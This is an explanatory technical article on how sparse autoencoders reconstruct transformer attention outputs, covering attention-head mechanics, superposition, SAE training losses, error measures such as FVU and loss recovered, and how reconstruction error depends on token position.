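# What Sparse Reconstructions of Attention Outputs Systematically Miss

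## How attention layers produce their output and how sparse autoencoders rebuild it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so a prediction can depend on earlier positions only through these layers.

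A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an attention layer's output vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. The sum never matches the original vector exactly, and what it can miss depends on what the attention layer computes and what the SAE's training rewards.

### One attention head, step by step

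*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the running vector at each position, as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through linear maps and adds its result back. An attention layer contains several heads, which do this in parallel.

Take one head at position $t$, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. (Biases and the normalisation step before each layer do not change the picture much, and the formulas below leave them out.) The head turns $x_t$ into a query vector, and turns each $x_i$ up to and including position $t$ into a key vector. The dot product of the two, scaled by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, is the attention score of the pair:

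$$s_{t,i} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

A softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

The head also computes a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$ for each position and averages the value vectors with the pattern as weights. Joining these averages end to end for all $H$ heads of the layer gives the concatenated head output, usually just called $z$:

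$$z_t^h = \sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}^h\, W_V^h x_i, \qquad z_t = [z_t^1, \dots, z_t^H]$$

An output matrix $W_O$ then maps $z$ to the attention output, which is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Because $W_O$ splits into one block per head, the attention output is also a plain sum over heads:

$$o_t = W_O z_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z_t^h$$

Suppose a head with two dimensions attends to two tokens, with scores 0.85 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into the pattern (0.7, 0.3), to two decimals. If the value vectors are (1, 0) for the first token and (0, 1) for the second, the weighted sum is 0.7 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). If the output matrix is the identity, the head adds (0.7, 0.3) to the residual stream.

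The four matrices of a head fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ inside the score, and they determine where the head attends. This is the QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear together as $W_O W_V$, and they determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. This is the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the attention-only models they studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only source of nonlinearity.

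The separation also affects behaviour. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit promotes "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever token it attends from.

The attention pattern affects the output only by weighting the value vectors. If both tokens in the example had the value vector (1, 0), every possible pattern would produce the output (1, 0).

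### More features than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property that the model represents, such as the text being in French, the current sentence being a question, or the word "board" being likely to come next. The common working assumption is that each feature has its own direction, and that the vector at a token is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. If those directions all had to be at right angles, a head with 64 dimensions could carry at most 64 features, which looks like far too few. In one of their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads were largely copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, and heads often have 64 or 128 dimensions, so the copied tokens cannot each have their own dimension.

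Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress synthetic features into a narrower layer and then recover them. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more than two of them along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out most of the small false signals.

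In the smallest case, a single number stores two non-negative features, $h = f_1 - f_2$. As long as only one of them is active, ReLU($h$) recovers $f_1$ and ReLU($-h$) recovers $f_2$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This fails only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$ if each is active independently with probability $p$. By contrast, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no linear decoder recovers more than half of the variance of each feature from one shared dimension, however rare the features are.

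The required width depends mainly on how many features are active at once. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly with the square of that number, while decoders that search for a sparse explanation can work with a width proportional to it, up to a logarithmic factor. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold a total number of features exponential in its number of neurons, even if later layers must read them linearly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that trained language models show strong superposition and that their loss falls with model width as its toy model predicts.

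If a vector is a sparse sum of overlapping directions, a natural approach is to search for those directions. Elhage and colleagues listed this as one way to address superposition. The method leaves the model unchanged, collects many activation vectors, and searches for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions in which every vector is a combination of only a few directions. Mathematicians had studied this problem, called sparse coding, for decades, and SAEs are the version of it that scales to language models.

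*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists four assumptions behind sparse autoencoders: the representation breaks up into independent features, each feature is a direction with a magnitude, only a few features are active at any time, and there are more features than dimensions. Any part of an activation that violates one of these assumptions has no compact description in the autoencoder's dictionary, so it is an obvious candidate for the reconstruction error.

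Good SAE results do not settle whether the assumptions hold, either. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) state in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the practical success of these methods does not directly test the superposition hypothesis. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

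### The autoencoder and its training loss

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ dimensions and a dictionary of $M \gg n$ directions,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{dec}$$

The encoder computes $M$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, then sums the results and adds a bias that is the same for every token. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the learned units latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself is supposed to have. A latent may match a whole feature, part of one, or none. The post *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* describes an early SAE on a two-layer language model, which had 16,384 latents for vectors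 of 512 dimensions, with about 12 active on an average token.

Training minimises a reconstruction term plus a price on using latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The main variants differ in the activation function $\sigma$ and in the penalty $S$.

The original recipe uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. L1 gives a usable gradient, but it penalises the size of the activations as well as the number of active latents. Suppose a latent has activation $f$ and a unit-length direction that overlaps with no other, and the true strength along that direction is $a$. Training then minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Every active latent is too small by the same amount, an error called shrinkage. The penalty therefore causes some of an L1-trained SAE's error, and this part lies along directions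 that the dictionary has already found.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction alone. On the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4, it reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at equal sparsity, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. But a fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active latents, and a latent can be set to zero just because others are stronger on that token. After training TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues replaced the rule with a threshold, chosen so that $k$ latents are active on average, which lets each latent switch on or off independently of the others.

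JumpReLU has such thresholds from the start. It leaves a value unchanged above a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and sets it to zero below. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) paired it with the L0 penalty, which counts active latents. Neither the count nor the jump gives a gradient for the threshold, so they estimated one from the activations in a narrow window around it. JumpReLU reconstructed the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. Both variants are still used, JumpReLU by McDougall and colleagues for the Gemma 3 models and TopK by Wang and colleagues.

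The count penalty replaces shrinkage with a cut-off. For the same isolated latent of strength $a$, leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the squared error, and including it adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. Including it therefore lowers the loss only if $a^2 > \lambda$. The reconstruction omits a faint signal even when the dictionary has a perfect direction for it, and the loss doesn't measure how much the model's later layers depend on that signal.

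### Reconstruction plus error

Since the SAE is only an approximation, the honest way to write the activation includes the remainder:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this equation. Its SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, left between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in $\varepsilon$, and it keeps the error terms as separate nodes in the diagrams that trace how the model reaches an answer. By contrast, *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition for the inputs of attention heads, calls the remainder irreducible, and drops it from the algebra that follows. This keeps the formulas short, but the derived rules omit whatever a head reads from the error.

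The two-token head from above shows how an error arises. Its output was (0.7, 0.3). Suppose the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0) and has no bias. The best reconstruction is then (0.7, 0), and the error is (0, 0.3). This error contains everything the head took from the second token, but the reconstruction still looks fairly good when measured by squared length, because the error accounts for only 0.09 of the output's 0.58, or about 16%.

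If we add the missing direction (0, 1) to the dictionary and train with the L0 penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, activating the second latent on this token would remove 0.09 of squared error but add a penalty of 0.1. The latent therefore stays off, and the error is still (0, 0.3). With the L1 penalty at the same $\lambda$, both latents would activate, each 0.05 too weakly. So a property can appear in the error because the dictionary has no latent for it, because the latent exists but did not activate, or because it activated at the wrong strength. We cannot tell which from the error vector alone.

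A small reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful description. If the head always attended to these two tokens in the proportion 7 to 3, a single latent pointing along (0.7, 0.3) would rebuild the output perfectly, but it would combine the two tokens' contributions into one unit.

### Before or after the output matrix

An SAE for an attention layer can work on $z$ or on the attention output, and the literature contains both. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose $z$, joined across all heads of the layer, because it keeps a record of which head contributed what. Each head has its own block of coordinates in $z$, so the decoder direction $d_i$ of a latent splits into one slice $d_{i,k}$ per head. The relative length of a slice,

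$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2},$$

indicates how strongly head $k$ writes that latent. The encoder side splits in the same way. Before the activation function, and leaving out the bias, a latent's activation is a dot product $w_i \cdot z_t$. With the attention pattern held fixed, this is a sum of separate contributions $a_{t,j}^h\, w_{i,h}\cdot W_V^h x_j$, one for each head $h$ and each source token $j$. Researchers can therefore trace a latent back to the tokens that set it off.

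The early post on the two-layer model describes a latent that activates when "board" is due next by induction, meaning the text is repeating an earlier sequence and the model copies what followed the first time. A single head accounted for 94% of the variance in this latent's activation, mostly through earlier "board" tokens. Another latent, active in questions that begin with "Which", drew on several heads. Latents like this are the reason for joining the heads' outputs before training the autoencoder.

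McDougall and colleagues also use the joined $z$, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Marks and colleagues and He and colleagues train on the attention output instead. This measures the error on the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, and it puts each latent's direction in the space that later layers read from. However, the heads' contributions have already been summed at this point, so a latent's direction no longer divides into one slice per head.

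Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each head in GPT-2 small. This suits their aim of writing out a single head's computation as rules, but these SAEs can't represent a feature that exists only in the combination of several heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with text, proposes giving each head its own encoder and using a shared decoder to predict the attention output from all the encoders' outputs. This design is a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts one vector from another, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

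If $z$ is a sparse sum of directions $d_i$, the attention output is a sum of the directions $W_O d_i$ with the same coefficients, so a dictionary for $z$ converts directly into one for the output. The early post called the choice between the two "basically a technicality" because this linear map connects them. The choice does change the training objective, since an SAE on $z$ minimises the length of the error $\varepsilon$, while the rest of the model receives $W_O\,\varepsilon$.

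In the two-token example, the missing piece makes up 16% of the squared length of $z$. If $W_O$ shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth, the output becomes (0.7, 0.03) and the missing piece makes up 0.2% of its squared length. If $W_O$ triples the second coordinate instead, the output becomes (0.7, 0.9) and the missing share is 62%.

Real output matrices stretch some directions far more than others. Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank of attention outputs, which is the exponential of the entropy of their normalised singular values. It equals the full dimension when the vectors spread evenly in every direction. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, against around 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams, and the pattern held across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They traced much of this reduction to $W_O$, which compresses $z$ into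 fewer dimensions. An SAE trained on $z$ can therefore use latents on variation that barely reaches the residual stream, and fewer on directions that $W_O$ amplifies. Results from one site are evidence about the other, but an error percentage measured at $z$ does not transfer to the attention output.

The training loss gives reasons to expect the reconstruction error to be concentrated in certain kinds of signal rather than spread evenly like noise, in which case its size alone would not describe it well. The loss averages squared error over tokens, so capturing a weak or rare signal lowers the loss only slightly. It also penalizes active latents, and this penalty is largest for signals that take many latents to describe. Attention outputs contain all these kinds of signal. The question is which parts of the output the reconstruction repeatedly misses, and why.

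## How much of the attention output is lost, and by which measure

One measure of an SAE's error is the distance between the reconstruction and the original activation vector. The other is how much worse the model's predictions get when later layers receive the reconstruction instead of the original. The two measures can disagree because a model can depend heavily on a small part of a vector. The choice of measure also affects whether attention layers look like the best or the worst place to put an SAE.

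### Three measures

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the error of a trivial guess that always outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than predicting the average output has an FVU of 1. Subtracting the average matters if a layer adds nearly the same vector at every token. The decoder's bias can supply that constant part without using any latents, so FVU doesn't count it as variance the SAE explains.

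To measure the effect on predictions, researchers run the model, replace one layer's activations with their reconstructions, and let the later layers continue from there. They then compare the next-token loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write $CE(x)$ for the loss of the untouched model and $CE(\hat{x})$ for the loss with the reconstruction in place. The delta loss is the difference:

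$$\Delta = CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)$$

Loss recovered compares this difference with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)}{CE(0) - CE(x)}$$

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Loss recovered is measured relative to how much the loss rises when a layer is removed, so two SAEs with the same score can add different amounts of loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Removing one of its layers raises the loss to 3.1, and replacing that layer's output with its SAE reconstruction raises it to 3.02, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 80%. Removing another layer raises the loss to 4.0, and using its SAE reconstruction raises it to 3.2. Loss recovered is again 1 − 0.2/1.0 = 80%, but the second SAE adds ten times as much loss.

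In real models the distortion can be much larger. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports raw losses for SAEs trained at several sites of Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B. The paper's Gated SAE decides separately which latents are active and how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first decision, which removes most of the shrinkage. For layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where the original loss is 2.5426, three of these SAEs with similar L0 compare as follows.

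| Site | L0 | Loss with the site zeroed | Loss with the SAE | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (z) | 55 | 2.5726 | 2.5448 | 0.0022 | 92.7% |
| MLP output | 54 | 2.6881 | 2.5557 | 0.0131 | 91.0% |
| Residual stream | 67 | 19.5891 | 2.6611 | 0.1185 | 99.3% |

The residual-stream SAE has the highest loss recovered of the three, but it raises the loss about 54 times as much as the attention SAE does. Zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, whereas removing this attention layer raises the loss by only 0.03.

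A small denominator also makes the scores of attention SAEs unstable. At layer 13 of the same model, removing attention raises the loss by 0.014. One Gated SAE with 13 active latents per token recovered 76.6% of that increase, while another with 28 recovered only 63.8%. This 12.8-point gap amounts to a difference of 0.0018 in loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute such reversals to difficulties in training.

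At layer 27 the attention SAEs scored above 100%. Two standard SAEs with an L0 that rounds to zero scored about 121%, although an SAE with no active latents outputs only its bias. The SAEs' training text differed from Gemma's pretraining data, and the model predicted that text better when a constant average replaced this layer's output. A score of 121% at this layer is therefore not evidence that the SAE found anything.

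The paper suggests either using the average activation instead of zero as the baseline or reporting the delta loss directly. The choice of measure does not affect rankings for a single layer of a single model, because each measure is a rescaled and shifted version of the others. It does matter when comparing layers, sites or models.

Delta loss also has a weakness. Because it is an average over tokens, it can be tiny even if the SAE fails completely on some rare kind of token. This matters here because the error may be concentrated in rare events. The attention SAE in the table raises the loss by an average of 0.0022 per token. The average would be the same if the SAE did no harm on 499 tokens out of 500 and raised the loss by 1.1 on the remaining one, which would cut the probability of the right token to a third of what it was.

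The average also depends on the text. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English.

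### What the first attention SAEs scored

Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on $z$ for every layer of GPT-2 Small. Loss recovered averaged about 85%, ranging from 76% at layer 8 to 99% at layer 0. Layer 0 needed only 3 active latents per token, possibly because its heads read the embeddings before any other layer has added to them. Layers 1 to 10 used 15 to 21 active latents per token, and loss recovered was between 76% and 90%. For an SAE on the second layer of a small two-layer model, loss recovered was 87%.

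They also trained one SAE on a larger model, at layer 6 of Gemma-2B. It recovered 75%, less than any layer of GPT-2 Small, although it used 90 latents per token. The comparison between the two models gives only percentages, and removing a layer raises the loss by very different amounts depending on the layer, so it can't show whether attention outputs get harder to reconstruct as models grow. In the Gemma-7B tables, the increase ranges from 0.014 to 0.54 among just four attention layers. Failing to recover a quarter of it would be negligible at the low end of that range but serious at the high end.

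Some of what these SAEs lost came from the training recipe. Kissane and colleagues closely followed the original setup and used an L1 penalty, which made their latents subject to shrinkage. Results from Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Pythia-2.8B suggest how much this can matter at $z$. At attention layer 20, a standard SAE with 52 active latents had a delta loss of 0.0046, and its reconstructions were about 10% too small. A Gated SAE with 37 active latents had a delta loss of 0.0032 and almost no shrinkage, even though its dictionary was a third smaller. Changing the recipe thus removed nearly a third of the delta loss, and the rest needs another explanation.

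### Attention compared with other sites

Do attention layers lose more than other parts of the model? The large SAE releases disagree.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on $z$, on MLP outputs and on the residual stream throughout Gemma 2 2B and 9B. FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for attention or MLP outputs. McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3, but the plot they cite shows only residual-stream SAEs, so their statement is weaker evidence than the Gemma 2 curves.

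Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that the explanation is size. A single layer's contribution is typically only a small fraction of the residual stream, so an error in reconstructing it disturbs the stream less. Suppose an attention output has 5% of the squared length of the stream it joins, and SAEs at both sites miss 10% of their input. The attention SAE then disturbs the stream by 0.5% of its squared length and the residual-stream SAE disturbs it by 10%, a twentyfold difference for later layers despite equal FVU. The raw losses for Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B fit this conjecture well.

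He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Llama Scope, reach the opposite ranking in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which are further trained to follow users' requests. By the measure they call delta loss, attention SAEs did worse than SAEs at the other two sites in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Poor reconstruction does not explain this result. In Qwen3-4B, the attention SAEs explained a high share of the variance, while SAEs on the MLP outputs of intermediate layers explained notably less but preserved the model's performance better.

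They suggest that MLP outputs and the residual stream may encode meaning more directly, while attention outputs depend more on interactions between tokens, so errors in attention outputs could have a larger effect on behaviour. For the 4B model, they add that relational patterns may be more distributed and therefore harder to recover. They do not test either explanation.

| SAEs | Models | Attention site | L0 | Worst site by reported delta loss |
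|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | z, before the output matrix | About 10 to several hundred | Residual stream |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | z, before the output matrix | 10 to 150 | Residual stream |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, instruction-tuned | Attention output, after the output matrix | 80 and 160 | Attention |

Sparsity probably does not explain the disagreement, since the ranges of L0 overlap. The SAEs' position could explain part of it, because the output matrix changes the size of an error in $z$, and the Qwen3 SAEs sit after that matrix. Gemma 2 also normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, so if a reconstruction of $z$ has the right direction but the wrong length, this step corrects the length. However, Pythia-2.8B has no such step, and there too the attention SAEs did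 far less damage than the residual-stream ones. The argument about size also applies both before and after the output matrix, because an attention output is a small part of the residual stream in either case.

He and colleagues also evaluated instruction-tuned models on educational web pages. When Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on users' prompts with an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, inserting an SAE sometimes lowered the loss. They explained that tuning does not train a model to predict what users write. Loss on ordinary web text may be a similarly poor guide to what an SAE does to a tuned model, though it isn't clear why this would make attention in particular look worse.

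The measure itself seems to be the most likely explanation. He and colleagues define their delta loss as the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered, which sounds more like loss recovered than a raw difference. If they did divide by the loss increase from removing the site, their ranking is close to what the Gemma-7B tables suggest. At layer 13 of that model, Gated SAEs with roughly 30 active latents recovered 64% of the loss for attention outputs, 76% for MLP outputs and over 99% for the residual stream, while the raw delta losses ran in the opposite order, at 0.005, 0.011 and 0.106. A table of raw losses for the Qwen3 SAEs would settle the matter. If it still showed attention as the worst site, the explanation by content would deserve much more consideration, because attention SAEs would be raising the loss more even though the vector is smaller.

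The better-documented result so far is that replacing one attention output with its reconstruction reduces the model's performance only slightly on average. But removing the layer entirely often has little effect too, so this result does not mean that the SAE describes the layer well.

### Whether the error is random noise

A reconstruction can be off by the same distance in many directions. If the error were random, it would contain nothing worth looking for, and its size would be a fair summary of it. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the error is random by replacing an activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation, and comparing how much each replacement changed the model's predictions.

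He measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$, which sums over all possible next tokens $v$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If a replacement keeps that probability the same but redistributes probability among the other tokens, the delta loss is zero even though the KL divergence is positive.

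On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, SAE reconstruction errors changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological, and shrinkage did not explain the gap. He also ran a basic version of the test on attention SAEs trained on $z$, where the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so at some layers the SAE error changed the predictions no more than random error did. He had expected a smaller gap because an attention SAE replaces one layer's contribution, whereas a residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of everything the model has computed so far.

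The test's weakness is how it chooses the random point. Gurnee used isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so much of this noise lies along directions where changes do little damage to the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the test with more realistic noise. They used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, either taken from real text or generated at random with the same covariance as real ones. Moving from the original activation $x$ towards another activation would have done extra damage, because that direction contains $-x$ and so partly erases the original signal.

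Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's finding that SAE errors change a model's predictions more than isotropic noise of the same size. Most of this gap disappeared when they used more realistic noise as the baseline. At layer 6 of the residual stream, SAE errors and realistic noise of the same size changed the predictions by nearly the same amount, across SAEs with different L0. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they do not explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the choice of baseline with further evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards activations it could have produced than to changes in random directions.

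This result means the error shouldn't be called "pathological", but it doesn't show that the error is meaningless. A difference between two real activations is made of the model's own signals. If an SAE error does as much harm as such a difference, that is consistent with the error also consisting largely of real signals. The test can't prove this, because covariance-matched noise, which shares only the overall shape of the data, did about as much harm as differences between real activations.

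In these experiments too, the size of an error did not fully determine how much harm it did. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled the error directions of ordinary SAEs to equal lengths, the errors of sparser SAEs did more harm. They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities. These typically have large squared errors, but the predictions barely changed until the perturbation reached a length of around 50, after which the damage rose steeply. An SAE can therefore score poorly on FVU even though its errors have little effect on the output.

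Lee and Heimersheim perturbed only the residual stream, so they did not run the improved test on attention outputs, but we can guess the direction of the result. Attention outputs fill fewer dimensions than residual-stream vectors do, largely because the output matrix compresses some directions of $z$. Isotropic noise added to $z$ should therefore have even more of its length in directions that barely affect the output, and a fairer baseline would probably lower the ratio of 0.9 to 1.7 further.

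### A predictable part and a remainder

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked a more direct question: can one predict the error from the activation? They fitted the best linear map $B$ from activations to errors, which splits every error into two parts:

$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + r(x)$$

In the two-token head from the previous section, the dictionary had no direction for the second coordinate, so the error was always whatever the head wrote there. This error is a linear function of the output, so $B$ would predict it perfectly. Now suppose the dictionary has that direction, but its latent switches on only above a threshold. The error is then the whole second coordinate below the threshold and zero above it. No linear map reproduces this, so part of the error ends up in the remainder $r(x)$.

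The experiments used residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to SAE error vectors on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A second linear fit predicted only the squared length of the error. For most SAEs it explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in that squared length, but less in the first and last few layers. So one can usually tell from an activation how badly the SAE will reconstruct it, without running the SAE, which would not be possible if the error were random noise.

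Shrinkage alone does not explain why the errors are predictable. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, and an error that is a fixed fraction of $x$ would be perfectly predictable. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, and pure shrinkage would have given a value close to 1. Engels and colleagues conclude that there are large linear subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn.

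They then checked whether the two parts differ. For one SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the parts were about equally large, they trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the remainder, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability tests. Both differences point towards unlearned features in the predictable part, but they are small, and neither part was easy to reconstruct sparsely.

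The remainder also hurts the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the predictable part perhaps helped slightly more than its size would suggest. They then kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents, using the same number of active latents. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the share of variance left in the remainder hardly changed, so the remainder does not come mainly from the encoder picking the wrong latents. At middle layers, it also stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew.

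Engels and colleagues used attention SAEs in this work only as predictors. They took the outputs of SAEs on earlier components, including an attention SAE from layer 19 of Gemma 2 9B, and used each to predict the error of a later residual-stream SAE. These outputs explained between 6% and 10% of the total error and between 4% and 14% of the remainder, so the earlier reconstructions still contained some of what the residual-stream SAE lost. These results don't measure what the attention SAE itself lost, and the paper does not split the error of attention SAEs.

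The same split would take little compute at $z$, where the SAEs for it already exist. Anyone who computes it will have to decide how to handle token position. SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of every context to keep that effect out of their results.

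## Token position and long contexts

SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, possibly in part because position is itself a signal that a dictionary represents badly. Later tokens also have more text before them, so an attention layer combines more material into each output, while the SAE describes that output with about the same number of latents.

### How position reaches an attention head

A head computes each score from the contents of two vectors. Unless something adds information about order, it can't distinguish a word that occurred one token ago from the same word fifty tokens ago. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream before the first layer. For token $w_t$ at position $t$,

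$$x_t = e_{w_t} + p_t$$

where $e$ is the token's vector and $p_t$ is the position's vector. The value matrix acts on this whole sum, so every value vector in the first layer contains a part $W_V\,p_i$, and the head's output contains a weighted average of those parts. A head that attends to the previous token passes on a trace of $p_{t-1}$. One that attends evenly to everything passes on the average of all position vectors so far, which changes slowly from token to token.

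Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use rotary embeddings instead, which add nothing to the residual stream. Each head rotates its queries and keys by an angle proportional to position just before it computes the scores. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, then

$$(R_t\,q)\cdot(R_i\,k) = q\cdot R_{i-t}\,k$$

so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where the pair sits in the text. Suppose the angle is 10° per position and both $q$ and $k$ are (1, 0). Two tokens six positions apart then get a score of cos 60° = 0.5, whether they are at positions 0 and 6 or at 100 and 106. (Real heads rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds.)

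The rotation does not change the value vectors, so position affects a head's output only by changing the attention weights. If a head always attends one token back, its output contains that token's content but does not indicate how far back the token was.

Attention outputs can carry information about position. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, studied transformers with no positional embeddings. They found that even a randomly initialised model encodes position strongly, because the variance of its self-attention shrinks along the sequence, and that the effect persists after pretraining. Later outputs vary less because they average over more tokens. The size of the output therefore reflects position, whereas an SAE's latents represent directions. An SAE that reconstructs late outputs less completely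 than early ones would distort this signal even if no latent were missing.

### Positional latents and the training context length

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream before layer 0 is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, which makes it a convenient place to see how a dictionary represents position. One SAE for this site has 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions and was trained on sequences of 128 tokens. Adding each token vector to each position vector generates every possible input to the SAE. Averaging a latent's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position then shows how the latent responds to position alone.

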